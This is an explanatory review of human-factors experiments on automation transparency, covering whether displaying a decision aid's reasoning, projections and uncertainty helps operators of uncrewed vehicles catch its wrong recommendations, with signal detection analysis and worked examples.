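# Does Showing an Automated Agent's Reasoning Help Operators Catch Its Wrong Recommendations?

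## The question and the experiment used to test it

Automation transparency is a design principle under which software that advises people shows them what it intends, how it reached its advice and what it expects to happen. Researchers have studied it mostly in work where mistakes have serious consequences, such as air traffic control, process control and the management of uncrewed vehicles. Typically, a decision aid proposes a plan, and a human operator accepts or rejects it. The aid is usually right, but when it is wrong, the operator has to catch the mistake. Part of the case for transparency is the hope that seeing the reasons will make a bad plan easier to spot. The question to test is therefore fairly narrow. Do operators reject more of the software's bad plans when they can see why it recommends them? Either answer is plausible, because the reasons could expose a mistake or make a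 plan look better than it is.

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) give a widely used definition of transparency in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. They define it as how well an interface lets an operator understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. The definition does not require transparency to increase trust. They argue that a display revealing an agent to be unreliable should lower the operator's trust, and that good design would match trust to how often the agent is right.

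Their model, SAT, sorts the information into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints considered. Level 3 covers projected outcomes, with their chances of success and their uncertainty. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time might decide well enough from only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

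Experimenters usually turn the levels into displays of low, medium and high transparency, which correspond roughly to level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, and all three. A "high" display contains different information in different tasks, so the task needs to be described in some detail.

### The vehicle-selection task

Researchers at the University of Western Australia (UWA) have run a series of experiments on this question using one task, which they designed in consultation with the Australian defence establishment. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates each completed 200 short missions, 100 with a low-transparency display and 100 with a high-transparency one.

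On each mission, the participant sees a map with a search area and two uncrewed vehicles, which may be aerial, ground or surface craft. The participant's job is to send the better vehicle. Each vehicle is described by three numbers: the time it needs to reach the search area, how easily third parties could discover it, and the fuel it would use. Lower is better on all three. A separate window shows the weight of each measure for that mission, in percentages that add up to 100. A mission statement also appears to make the task look realistic, but it doesn't affect which vehicle is better.

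The experimenters set the weights beforehand, which largely determines how hard the mission is. If the weights are 80, 10 and 10 per cent, the participant only has to work out which vehicle does better on the heaviest capability, because the other two together cannot outweigh it. If they are 45, 45 and 10, no single capability decides the answer, so the participant has to work out which vehicle does better on two of the three.

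The numbers beside the vehicles are starting values, which hazards can change. Every map shows four hazards, such as rain or a thunderstorm, as yellow symbols. Next to each symbol is a letter for the capability it affects (T for time, D for discoverability, F for fuel) and a signed number for the size of the effect. An alerts window repeats this information in text. A hazard counts only if its symbol lies on a vehicle's route; the others are distractors. The participant has to find the one to three hazards that count, add or subtract their effects, and then compare the vehicles on the capabilities that matter most.

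The Recommender, the automated aid, performs the same calculation and proposes one vehicle as Plan A, with the other as Plan B. The participant has 25 seconds to choose A or B, and running out of time counts as an error. Feedback then shows whether the Recommender and the participant were each right. In the 2024 experiment the Recommender was right on 75 per cent of missions, though participants were told only that it was reasonably reliable. Checking its arithmetic within the time limit was feasible, since in practice missions without the aid the students had chosen the right vehicle about 83 per cent of the time and had taken about 14 seconds when they chose correctly.

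### One mission, worked through

Suppose travel time carries 80 per cent of the weight, and discoverability and fuel carry 10 per cent each. The base travel times, invented for this example, are 30 minutes for vehicle 1 and 42 for vehicle 2. A storm on vehicle 1's route adds 14 minutes, and no hazard affects vehicle 2. Vehicle 1 therefore needs 44 minutes, 2 more than vehicle 2, so vehicle 2 is the right choice whatever the figures for discoverability and fuel.

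The Recommender adds 10 minutes for the storm instead of 14, an error given as an example in the task description of *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023). Its total for vehicle 1 is 40 minutes, which is less than 42, so it proposes vehicle 1 as Plan A.

With low transparency, the operator sees the proposal and a table of the three weights, with taller rows for heavier weights. The screen does not show how the Recommender treated the storm. The map still shows 30 minutes, 42 minutes and a storm marked +14, so an operator can find that Plan A is wrong, but only by solving the mission from scratch.

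High transparency adds "better" or "poorer" labels to the table for each vehicle on each capability, and a graph with one bar per vehicle for each capability, where a shorter bar means a better score. Vehicle 1's travel-time bar contains the total, 40, and has a storm symbol with "+10" above it. The map shows 14 for the storm. An operator who compares the 10 with the 14 will find the mistake, and then needs to redo only one addition to see that it changes the answer.

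The same display also contains much that favours the wrong plan. Vehicle 1 has the shorter bar for travel time, a green border marking that bar as the winner, and the label "better" in the tallest row of the table. These all follow correctly from the wrong figure, so the graph and the table are consistent with each other. An operator can find the error only by comparing them with the map or the alerts window.

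The Recommender makes two kinds of mistakes. It can miscalculate a hazard, as it does here, or omit one. In this mission, an omission would leave vehicle 1's time at 30 minutes and produce the same wrong advice. The two errors look different on the screen, and the size of the difference depends on the level of transparency. The medium level below comes from the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, where the bars showed final scores but not the calculations behind them.

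| Transparency | Storm miscalculated (+10 for +14) | Storm omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Weights only | Weights only |
| Medium | Weights; bar for vehicle 1 at 40 | Weights; bar for vehicle 1 at 30 |
| High | Weights; bar at 40, with storm symbol and "+10" | Weights; bar at 30, with no storm symbol |

The map shows the same correct information in all six cells, so operators can find an error at any level of transparency. In this task, transparency changes how much work that takes. A low-transparency group can therefore still reject a fair number of bad plans.

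Some errors in the Recommender's reasoning do not make its recommendation wrong. If vehicle 2 had needed 50 minutes, vehicle 1 would have been faster whether it took the 40 minutes the Recommender calculated or the true 44, so Plan A would still have been right. Tatasciore and colleagues included such errors in 10 per cent of the missions on which the advice was correct. Without them, participants could have learned to choose Plan B whenever they noticed a wrong number, and the experiment would have measured proofreading more than judgement.

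### How the versions differ

The UWA group has changed the design between experiments, and some of the changes affect what the scores mean. In their 2023 study, Gegoff and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per mission and compared two reliabilities, 65 and 90 per cent. Besides choosing a plan, participants had to state whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A mission with the right plan but a harmless error in the figures counted as unreliable. When Plan A was correct, participants scored a "hit" only if they chose it and also judged the information correctly. This standard is stricter than the 2024 experiment's, so the two hit rates are not directly comparable.

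Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, set reliability at 80 per cent. The time limit was 24 seconds in one experiment and 30 in another, and on some missions participants could choose whether to see the high-transparency display. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, withheld the recommendation on half of the missions to separate the effect of extra information from that of advice. In both Gegoff experiments, 60 per cent of missions had the harder kind of weighting.

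The participants were mainly students who learned the task on the day of the experiment. They did one task at a time and found out immediately whether they had been right. The researchers point out that managing real vehicles involves more complex information and several tasks at once, and that experts may use such displays differently.

### Scoring the operator's choices

The agent's advice can be right or wrong, and the operator can accept or reject it, so there are four possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues name these outcomes using terms from signal detection theory, a framework for analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence.

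| | Operator accepts (Plan A) | Operator rejects (Plan B) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Hit | Miss (disuse) |
| Advice is wrong | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection |

In the vehicle task, misuse means accepting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice. Both terms have broader meanings in earlier work. In 1997, for example, Parasuraman and Riley used misuse for over-reliance on automation in general, including failures to monitor it.

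Chen and colleagues also list a fifth possibility, in which the operator overrides a bad plan but substitutes another bad one. This can't happen in the UWA task, because with two vehicles anyone who rejects a wrong Plan A gets the right answer. That simplifies the measurement, but it also makes the task easier than much real work, where an operator who rejects a bad plan still has to find a better one.

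Two rates follow from the table. The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects, so it directly measures error catching. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute for either, because with a Recommender that is right three times in four, a participant who clicks Plan A every time without looking at the map scores 75 per cent without catching any wrong recommendations.

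Both rates depend on the operator's general readiness to agree as well as on the ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who becomes more agreeable across the board will accept more right advice and more wrong advice, and will look better on one rate and worse on the other. Signal detection theory offers separate measures of the two, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls discriminability and response bias. Let H be the share of right advice that the operator accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts, so that F is one minus the correct rejection rate. Then:

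d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to compute measures of this family, and a teaching handout from the University of Birmingham gives d′ in the form above. A larger d′ means the operator is better at telling right advice from wrong. A negative c means the operator is biased towards agreeing with the automation, and a positive c means the operator is biased towards disagreeing.

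Two operators can be equally good at telling right advice from wrong, as measured by d′, and still catch different numbers of errors. A hypothetical operator who accepts 84 per cent of right advice and 16 per cent of wrong advice has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0, and stops 84 of every hundred bad plans. Another who accepts 98 per cent of right advice and 50 per cent of wrong advice also has a d′ of about 2, but has a c of about −1 and stops only 50. An improvement in d′ may therefore not mean that operators catch more errors, so a reader also has to look at the correct rejection rate.

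Since z has no finite value at 0 or 1, the UWA researchers replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of missions the rate is based on. In the 2024 experiment, each block of 100 missions contained 25 wrong recommendations, so a participant who rejected all of them was assigned an F of 0.02. With only 25 such missions, one more correct rejection raises a participant's correct rejection rate by four percentage points, while one more hit raises the hit rate, which is based on 75 missions, by little more than one.

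### Three positions

Researchers have drawn three different conclusions about how transparency affects operators' handling of bad advice. The first is that showing an agent's reasoning helps operators reject wrong advice. Chen and colleagues hold this view, and they expected a transparent interface to greatly reduce both misuse and disuse. The second is that shown reasoning makes wrong advice more believable. Its supporters can point to a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which, according to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency went with fewer correct rejections and more automation bias, the habit of using the automation's output in place of one's own search for information. The third is that transparency helps only operators who check the advice, and only when checking can reveal the error. This fits the suspicion of Gegoff and colleagues that people scrutinise even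 a detailed display less closely once the automation has proved highly reliable.

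## The case that showing an agent's reasoning helps operators reject wrong advice

Operators often have information that the planning agent lacks, such as a commander's message or a patrol's report. The agent may then recommend the wrong plan even if its calculations are correct. If it shows its reasons, the operator can compare them with the message or report and notice what they leave out. An operator who sees only the plan has to work out alone whether the missing information matters.

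The US Army Research Laboratory group that produced the SAT model has pressed this argument hardest. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, illustrate it with an agent that plans around three constraints. The operator knows, perhaps from an intelligence report, that the third constraint is unimportant. If the screen lists the constraints, the operator can tell the agent to ignore the third and plan again. Otherwise, the operator may never realise that an irrelevant constraint has made the plan worse.

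A display that can expose an irrelevant constraint can also show that the agent considered the right things, which gives the operator less reason to override a sound plan. The group calls the result calibrated trust, meaning that operators rely on the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues add that showing where a fairly unreliable agent is unsure can raise trust in it, though they admit this may seem counterintuitive. Trust can rise because operators learn that the agent flags the cases where it is likely to fail.

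Part of the motivation came from the laboratory's earlier work with RoboLeader, a software agent that acted as an intermediary between one operator and a team of robots. RoboLeader reduced operators' workload and improved their performance, but when the researchers gave it a high level of autonomy, operators became complacent and showed automation bias. This worried the researchers because an operator who has stopped following what the agent does will not notice its mistakes. Showing the reasoning was meant to get operators to follow the agent's actions again.

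The argument works only if the operator has the missing information and sees how it affects the plan. The displayed reasons must also be the ones that produced the recommendation. Both conditions held in the group's best-known experiment.

### The multi-vehicle experiment

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had participants act as the operator in a simplified version of IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project in which one person plans and supervises missions by uncrewed aerial, ground and naval vehicles defending a coastal base. As in the Western Australian task, participants chose between the agent's recommendation, Plan A, and an alternative, Plan B.

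Participants had information that the agent's recommendations did not reflect. Before each objective arrived, they watched the vehicles' positions and status and received four messages, which could be patrol reports, vehicle updates or notes about what the commander wanted. Two of the four messages were relevant to the coming decision. On three of every eight missions, this outside information made Plan B the better choice.

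Each participant completed 24 missions, eight at each of three transparency levels. Every participant used all three displays, so the comparison is between the same people under different conditions, and the researchers varied which missions went with which display. The displays differed as follows:

- The low-transparency display gave the basic plan, for example that a particular vehicle would search a particular sector, with no reason for preferring it.
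- The medium display added the agent's reasoning. A text box covered factors such as speed, coverage, vehicle capabilities and the environment, and a graphic that the researchers called a sprocket showed the factors as wedges of different sizes and colours.
- The high display added uncertainty. A wedge or a vehicle icon became transparent where the agent was unsure, and the text box gained a line such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

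Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) write in *Humans and Autonomy*, an Army Research Laboratory report, that the high display showed the agent's projected outcomes as well as its confidence.

A hypothetical mission shows how the medium display could help. Suppose an unknown boat is approaching the base, and an earlier message told the operator that the commander cared more about wide sensor coverage than a quick arrival. The agent doesn't have that message and recommends Plan A, which uses the fastest vehicle. With the low display, the operator has to remember the message, recall which vehicle has the better sensors, and work out that Plan B suits the commander better. The medium display shows speed as the biggest wedge, so the operator can see at once that Plan A depends on the consideration the commander ranked second.

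The first two columns of figures below show the experiment's acceptance and rejection rates, as reported in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The review gives the medium and high rates directly and the low rates as 11 and 12 points below medium. The remaining columns are calculated from those group averages, using the formulas for d′ and c from the previous section, so they are approximate.

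| Transparency | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Overall accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 76% | 55% | 68% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Medium | 87% | 67% | 80% | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| High | 89% | 81% | 86% | 2.1 | −0.2 |

Response time and workload did not increase with transparency, and participants trusted the agent's recommendations more with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one.

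These results support the position. Adding the reasoning raised the acceptance of right plans and the rejection of wrong plans by about the same amount. Adding the uncertainty information raised the rejection of wrong plans by a further 14 points, a statistically significant increase, but changed the acceptance of right plans by only two points, which was not significant. Bhaskara concludes that the uncertainty information encouraged operators to question the agent and overrule it when it was wrong.

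The calculated d′ rises at each step, so participants seem to have become better at telling right advice from wrong. If the displayed doubts had simply made them more suspicious of everything, they would have rejected more good plans as well as more bad ones, and they did not. The value of c stays slightly negative at every level, so participants kept a mild leaning towards agreement.

Accepting Plan A every time would have scored 62.5 per cent overall, and participants with the low-transparency display did only about six points better. They were getting some value from the messages, but far from all of it.

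The improvement is modest in absolute terms. Each block of eight missions contained three wrong plans, and the average participant caught about 1.7 of them with the low display and 2.4 with the high one. Participants still accepted about one wrong plan in five with the high display. Whether the benefit is large depends on how much harm a wrong plan does.

### Separating projection from uncertainty

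Because the high display showed projections and uncertainty together, the first experiment could not show which of them led people to reject more bad plans. Stowers and several of the same colleagues ran a second experiment to test them separately. Barnes and colleagues describe its three conditions as goals and reasoning; goals, reasoning and projected outcomes; and all of these plus uncertainty. No condition showed the plan alone, so the second experiment can test the effect of adding projected outcomes and uncertainty to the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning itself helps.

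The reasoning in this version consisted of weights for time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, along with statements supporting each plan, such as that one of the aircraft was the fastest available. The projection display showed ratings of how well each plan would do on those four measures and a sentence on what to expect. The uncertainty display showed something the agent was unsure of and the assumption it had made in response. In one example, the agent was unsure how long a search for a man would take and assumed that the vehicles would find him quickly. An assumption like that gives the operator something specific to check, since someone who has read the patrol reports may know that the man is well hidden.

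Barnes and colleagues report that uncertainty information improved performance overall, most evidently in correct rejections. Acceptance of right plans followed the same trend. In the first experiment, too, the last addition mainly affected the rejection of bad plans.

It is less clear how much showing uncertainty helped on its own. The group's clearest comparison is between the full display and the one with reasoning only, and the full display adds both projections and uncertainty. Operators also performed better overall with projections but no uncertainty than with reasoning alone. Projections and uncertainty together seem to have helped operators reject bad plans, and uncertainty probably contributed. The group wanted more research on uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, the original report named the displays with the highest and lowest hit rates without giving the statistics, so the size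 of the effect is also unclear.

The published descriptions do not quite agree. In a later journal article, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) describe a similar base-defence task with three conditions: basic information alone, basic information with reasoning, and basic information with reasoning and uncertainty. They do not list projection. They found better performance and better calibrated trust in the high-transparency conditions, with no significant increase in perceived workload. If this is the same experiment under different labels, Stowers and colleagues attribute to uncertainty some of the benefit that Barnes and colleagues would attribute to projection. If it is a separate experiment, it supports showing reasoning but did not test projection.

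This time, Stowers and colleagues found that participants took longer to respond when given the extra information, probably because there was more to read. According to Bhaskara, participants also rated the display that showed uncertainty as the least usable, though they accepted right plans most often when using it. So designers who choose a display based on operators' preferences might reject the one that leads to the best decisions.

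### Supporting evidence from other tasks

The laboratory's other experiments are relevant to parts of the argument. In one, participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while following a small robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. The robot's display had four versions, and the researchers paused the simulation to ask participants what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen next. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included projections than when it showed only the robot's state and reasons. Adding uncertainty information gave no further benefit.

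This is evidence for the middle step of the argument, that a fuller display gives the operator a better understanding of the agent. But according to Bhaskara, understanding of the robot's reasoning differed significantly only between the display with projections and the display with reasons. Adding the reasons to the basic display did not significantly improve people's understanding of the reasons. Participants also did not accept or reject any plans, so the experiment did not directly test whether they would catch errors.

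Barnes and colleagues also describe a simulation by Wang and colleagues in which a robot explained its decisions in text messages. Preliminary results suggested that participants who understood the basis of the robot's decisions misused it less and more often relied appropriately on low-ability robots. In the laboratory's convoy experiments, led by Wright, giving a short reason reduced acceptance of bad route advice, but adding the time of the report undid the gain.

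### What the first review concluded

Bhaskara's review covers five studies from 2015 and 2016, and its conclusions are more guarded than the group's own. Showing an agent's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information beyond that did not reliably help and sometimes made performance worse. Response time and workload did not change in most of the studies. The findings on trust and usability were inconsistent, partly because the experimenters included different information in their "high" displays.

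The review separates rejecting wrong advice from accepting right advice, which shows how little evidence there was on rejection. Two of the five studies did not ask operators to accept or reject a recommendation. The other three scored how accurately operators did so. Mercado and colleagues reported a separate correct rejection rate. Wright and colleagues reported wrong acceptances separately but combined the two kinds of correct response into one figure, and the report on the second multi-vehicle experiment lacked full results. So in 2017, the evidence that reasoning helps people reject bad advice came largely from one experiment, with partial support from two more, and all three were by researchers at or connected with the laboratory that proposed the model.

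In the nuclear control-room experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2021), transparency had benefits for automation of individual plant components but not for automation that carried out procedures itself. The paper reports general performance rather than how often operators rejected wrong advice, so it does not settle whether transparency helps them do so.

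### How far the evidence carries the argument

Mercado and colleagues' result depends on very few wrong recommendations. Each participant met three at each transparency level, so one different click changed an individual's correct rejection rate by about 33 percentage points. Scores this coarse are noisy, but the noise does not by itself favour one display over another, and averaging over participants removes much of it. The more serious limitation is that the agent was wrong on only nine missions in the whole experiment. We can infer from a statistical test across participants that other people would probably behave the same way on those nine missions, but not whether the displays would help on a new mission in which the relevant message was vaguer or the display gave less prominence to the factor that mattered.

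The agent also made the kind of mistake that suits the argument for showing its reasoning. Bhaskara notes that its recommendations were sometimes wrong, but the information supporting them was always accurate. The Western Australian Recommender, by contrast, can show a wrong total as its reason. Mercado and colleagues' results are therefore evidence that true reasons help people notice what an agent left out, but weak evidence about the effect of false reasons.

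It is also unclear what exactly helped. When the medium display showed that a plan offered speed or good coverage, it revealed the agent's reasoning, but it also gave participants facts about the vehicles that they needed for their own decision. Someone who ignored the recommendation and used the display as a summary of the options would have done better too. The distinction may not matter to a commander who only wants fewer bad plans carried out, but it matters for the theory, because the group's explanation is that operators understand the agent better and so know when to trust it. Bhaskara points out that the studies had not tested whether transparency improved operators' mental model of the agent, and that only the squad-robot experiment had measured their awareness of the situation. The Western Australian group later investigated this question by withholding some recommendations.

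The participants in the multi-vehicle experiments were playing the role of operators, and most of this literature relies on people who are new to the task. This could bias the results in either direction. Novices may gain more from a list of reasons than experts, who could have worked the reasons out for themselves. But the argument relies on operators recognising what an agent has overlooked, and experience should improve that skill. Barnes and colleagues report that gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in one's own control of attention all affected how people worked with agents in the RoboLeader studies. Culture may matter as well. Chen's presentation *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) describes an experiment in which the effects of transparency differed between participants from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey. The Taiwanese participants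 were more inclined than the others to accept recommendations from an agent that gave no reasons.

Many reports also give only overall accuracy. Mercado and colleagues used five right plans and three wrong ones. With that mixture, a hypothetical display that raised acceptance of right plans from 76 to 95 per cent, but did not help people catch errors, would raise overall accuracy from 68 to 80 per cent. The real medium display achieved the same overall score, but it also raised rejection of wrong plans by 12 points. A reader shown only the overall scores could not distinguish the two displays, although operators using the hypothetical one would still accept nearly half of the agent's wrong plans.

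Operators also get regular reminders to pay attention when their agent is wrong on three missions in eight. Few organisations would field a planner that is wrong that often, so this evidence is strongest under conditions that most operators would not face.

Chen's 2021 summary was that operators perform better and calibrate their trust better as transparency increases, without a significant rise in workload. But Chen also acknowledged, citing an Australian experiment that Bhaskara and colleagues published that year, that information about projected outcomes may lead operators to trust an unreliable agent too much.

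## The case that shown reasoning makes wrong advice more believable

Chen's worry about projected outcomes raises a possibility that the Army laboratory's theory does not predict. A display that makes good advice easier to trust may also make bad advice easier to trust. If so, operators would accept more wrong plans with the reasoning on the screen than without it.

### From an orderly display to an accepted error

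The argument is that operators take a detailed, tidy account of the software's advice as a sign that the software has done its work properly, and so as a reason to agree. Because the plan now seems sound, they check it less carefully, or not at all, and miss errors that a check would have exposed.

The operator's inference in the second step is understandable. A colleague's detailed explanation of a plan is some evidence that they have thought about the problem, because people who haven't usually struggle to give one. Software that fills in a template doesn't have that difficulty. The Western Australian Recommender shows the same kinds of bars, green borders and "better" labels for a wrong plan as for a right one.

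How far a display should change an operator's mind depends on whether it looks different when the advice is wrong. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

odds that the advice is right, after seeing the display = odds before × P(display | advice right) ÷ P(display | advice wrong)

A Recommender that is right three times in four starts at odds of 3 to 1 that its advice is right. Its graph is neat on every mission, whether the advice is right or wrong, so an operator who notices only the neatness should stay at 3 to 1. According to the credibility argument, however, neatness alone raises many operators' confidence. An operator who compares the storm value on the graph with the value on the map has good reason to become more or less confident, because the result of that comparison differs between right and wrong advice.

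The third step draws on theories of how people monitor machines, which Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) discuss. According to these theories, people attend to information, and process it more deeply, when they expect it to be valuable. An operator who already thinks the plan is sound expects little from checking it. People also tend to avoid mental effort, and a plausible explanation gives them a reason to stop checking early. Gegoff and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that pairing extra information with a recommendation may promote automation bias. This could happen, for example, if operators know the recommendation before they read the figures and so read the figures as support for it.

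The 2024 vehicle experiment shows the effect of a sign of competence alone. For 67 of the 131 participants, Tatasciore and colleagues added a label to each recommendation saying the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had taught these participants that the labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the high label appeared on 45 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones, and the lower label on 30 right and 20 wrong.

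With the high label, participants accepted 91 per cent of right advice, compared with 87 per cent under the lower label, but rejected 64 per cent of wrong advice, compared with 74 per cent. They also made their correct decisions about 1.7 seconds faster. Sensitivity, d′, did not differ significantly, so the high label made participants more willing to agree without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

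It was reasonable for these participants to rely on an accurate label, but the extra detail of the high-transparency display did not reliably stop them from accepting more wrong advice when the label was high. Their rejection of wrong advice fell from 75 to 67 per cent on that display and from 74 to 62 per cent on the low-transparency display, and the difference between the two falls was not significant. These rates are noisy because each block had only five wrong recommendations under the high label. Applying the result to shown reasoning also requires assuming that operators respond to a well-organised graph as they do to an explicit statement of confidence.

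*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) separates the general effect of an explanation from its use in finding a particular error. Participants used an imperfect decision aid in a simplified ship-collision task. In the first of two experiments, the transparency came from instructions that told some participants which attributes of the situation the aid used. These participants followed the aid more and performed better as a result.

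Instructions read beforehand might help people guess where the aid is likely to go wrong, but they can't show that it has made a mistake on the current case. The credibility argument therefore predicts more compliance. The better performance is a reminder that more compliance can help, because following an imperfect aid more often is a good policy if the aid is right often enough.

### An experiment in which operators caught fewer errors

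*Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Bhaskara et al., 2021) reports the main vehicle experiment behind this position. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), a review of 17 experiments, describes a design that appears to match it. In that design, participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for a task with the help of a system that offered two plans. They had to check the plans against a set of criteria and pick the better one. The plans differed in the time needed to reach the search area, the time needed to search it, and fuel consumption.

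In their 2024 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues report poorer sensitivity along with greater automation bias and fewer correct rejections. Loft, a co-author, also worked on the original experiment. The paper gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it supports the claim that transparency can lead operators to catch fewer errors, but it doesn't establish how many more wrong plans get through.

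The loss of sensitivity (d′) is the most informative of the three findings. A greater readiness to agree could by itself have left d′ unchanged, so participants seem to have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, even though they had more information. Reduced checking would explain this, because participants who stop making a comparison that helped them separate good plans from bad ones lose that information, and the extra graphics may not replace it.

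The review by van de Merwe and colleagues seems to report the opposite, because it credits an experiment with "the Recommender" with improved decision accuracy under higher transparency. If this is the same experiment, the two accounts can still both be true. Suppose that an aid is right on 75 per cent of missions, and that a richer display changes a group's behaviour as follows (the rates are invented):

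| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Overall accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display | 80% | 70% | 77.5% | 1.4 |
| Richer display | 90% | 48% | 79.5% | 1.2 |

The group shown the reasoning accepts 52 per cent of wrong plans instead of 30 and is worse at telling right plans from wrong ones, but its overall accuracy still rises by two points. Right plans are three times as common as wrong ones, so a 10-point gain on the right ones outweighs a 22-point loss on the wrong ones.

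The accounts could also refer to different steps in transparency. Adding the agent's reasoning might help while adding its projected outcomes does harm, which would fit Chen's reading of the experiment. A projected outcome is a conclusion about how well the plan should turn out, so if the underlying calculation is wrong, the projection will be wrong too.

### Paying to check the advice

Most experiments in this literature infer from people's choices whether they checked the advice. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured checking directly in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants assigned the best vehicle to each mission with advice from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong, and they could pay to verify the advice with a calculator. Some participants saw a low-transparency version of the aid and others a high-transparency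 version. Risk also varied, with a wrong choice costing participants more money on some missions than on others.

On high-risk missions, participants verified the advice more often, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported a higher workload. Participants with the more transparent display used the calculator less, but their decisions were no more accurate and their workload was no different. High-risk decisions took longer than low-risk ones, except with the more transparent display.

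Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit, since operators saved effort and time. Under the credibility argument, the same result is a warning sign. Both readings are consistent with a simple account of when a check is worth its price. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, given everything the operator has seen, L the loss from accepting wrong advice, and k the fee for the calculator. If the calculator would expose any error and the operator would otherwise accept the plan, checking pays when

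p × L > k

Raising the stakes increases the loss from following wrong advice (L), so participants should check more, and they did. Transparency can reduce checking by lowering the operator's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong (p), but it matters whether the true chance has fallen too.

In an invented example, the fee for checking is 5 cents, the loss from following wrong advice is 40 cents, and the advice is wrong a quarter of the time. Without further information, checking saves 10 cents on average and costs 5, so it is worth doing. If the operator compares the figures on the display with the map, finds that they match, and has good reason to put the chance of an error at 5 per cent, a check would save only 2 cents on average, so skipping it is sensible. If instead the operator feels 95 per cent sure because the display looks thorough, but the true chance of an error is still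 25 per cent, skipping the check saves 5 cents and loses 10 on average.

Telling the two apart would require the outcomes of the missions where the advice was wrong, split by whether the participant used the calculator. The next table shows what happens to 100 wrong recommendations in three invented groups, assuming that everyone who uses the calculator finds the error.

| | Low transparency | High transparency, display does part of the checking | High transparency, display only reassures |
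|---|---|---|---|
| Checked with the calculator and rejected | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Not checked | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Rejected without the calculator | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Total rejected | 70 | 70 | 55 |

Participants in both high-transparency groups use the calculator a third less often. Those who get real help from the display make up for the missing checks by rejecting half of the unchecked wrong advice instead of a quarter. Those who get only reassurance still reject a quarter, and they accept 15 more wrong plans.

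It would also be useful to know on which missions operators checked less. Operators who read the display well should save most of the fees on missions where the advice is right and keep checking when something doesn't match, while those who are merely reassured will check less whether the advice is right or wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide a rise in the acceptance of wrong advice. If an aid is right three times in four, accepting its right advice 5 points more often would exactly cancel rejecting its wrong advice 15 points less often. The finding that transparency did not lead to more accurate decisions is therefore compatible with a real saving in fees and with a hidden rise in misuse. However, the experiment gives no evidence that transparency lowered accuracy, and if accuracy was equal, participants with more transparency paid less in fees for the same result.

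A later experiment used the same money-based method but did not reproduce the effect of risk. In the first experiment of their 2025 paper, Tatasciore and colleagues marked missions as low or high risk for 73 students and warned them that wrong choices would reduce their bonus, especially on high-risk missions. Risk did not significantly affect how often the students accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, or how quickly they made correct decisions. Nor did it significantly affect how often they chose the high-transparency display, which they selected on 37 per cent of low-risk missions and 40 per cent of high-risk ones.

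The researchers considered whether the students saw little real risk, but thought it unlikely because the method had worked before. The two tasks also differed in that the later one had no calculator to buy, so a student who wanted to be careful could only look harder at the same screen within 24 seconds. Each mission also began with a six-second preview of the weights and hazards. Raising the stakes may help operators catch errors only when they have some extra check available, but nobody has tested that in this task.

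In the third of Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear control-room experiments, licensed operators monitored an automated agent as it ran the plant and intervened when necessary. Some had dedicated displays that showed the agent's current step, its alerts, and its past and planned activities. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators with these displays verified system information less often and detected fewer deviations in the plant's processes than those without them. Their workload and their success in reaching the task's goals did not differ.

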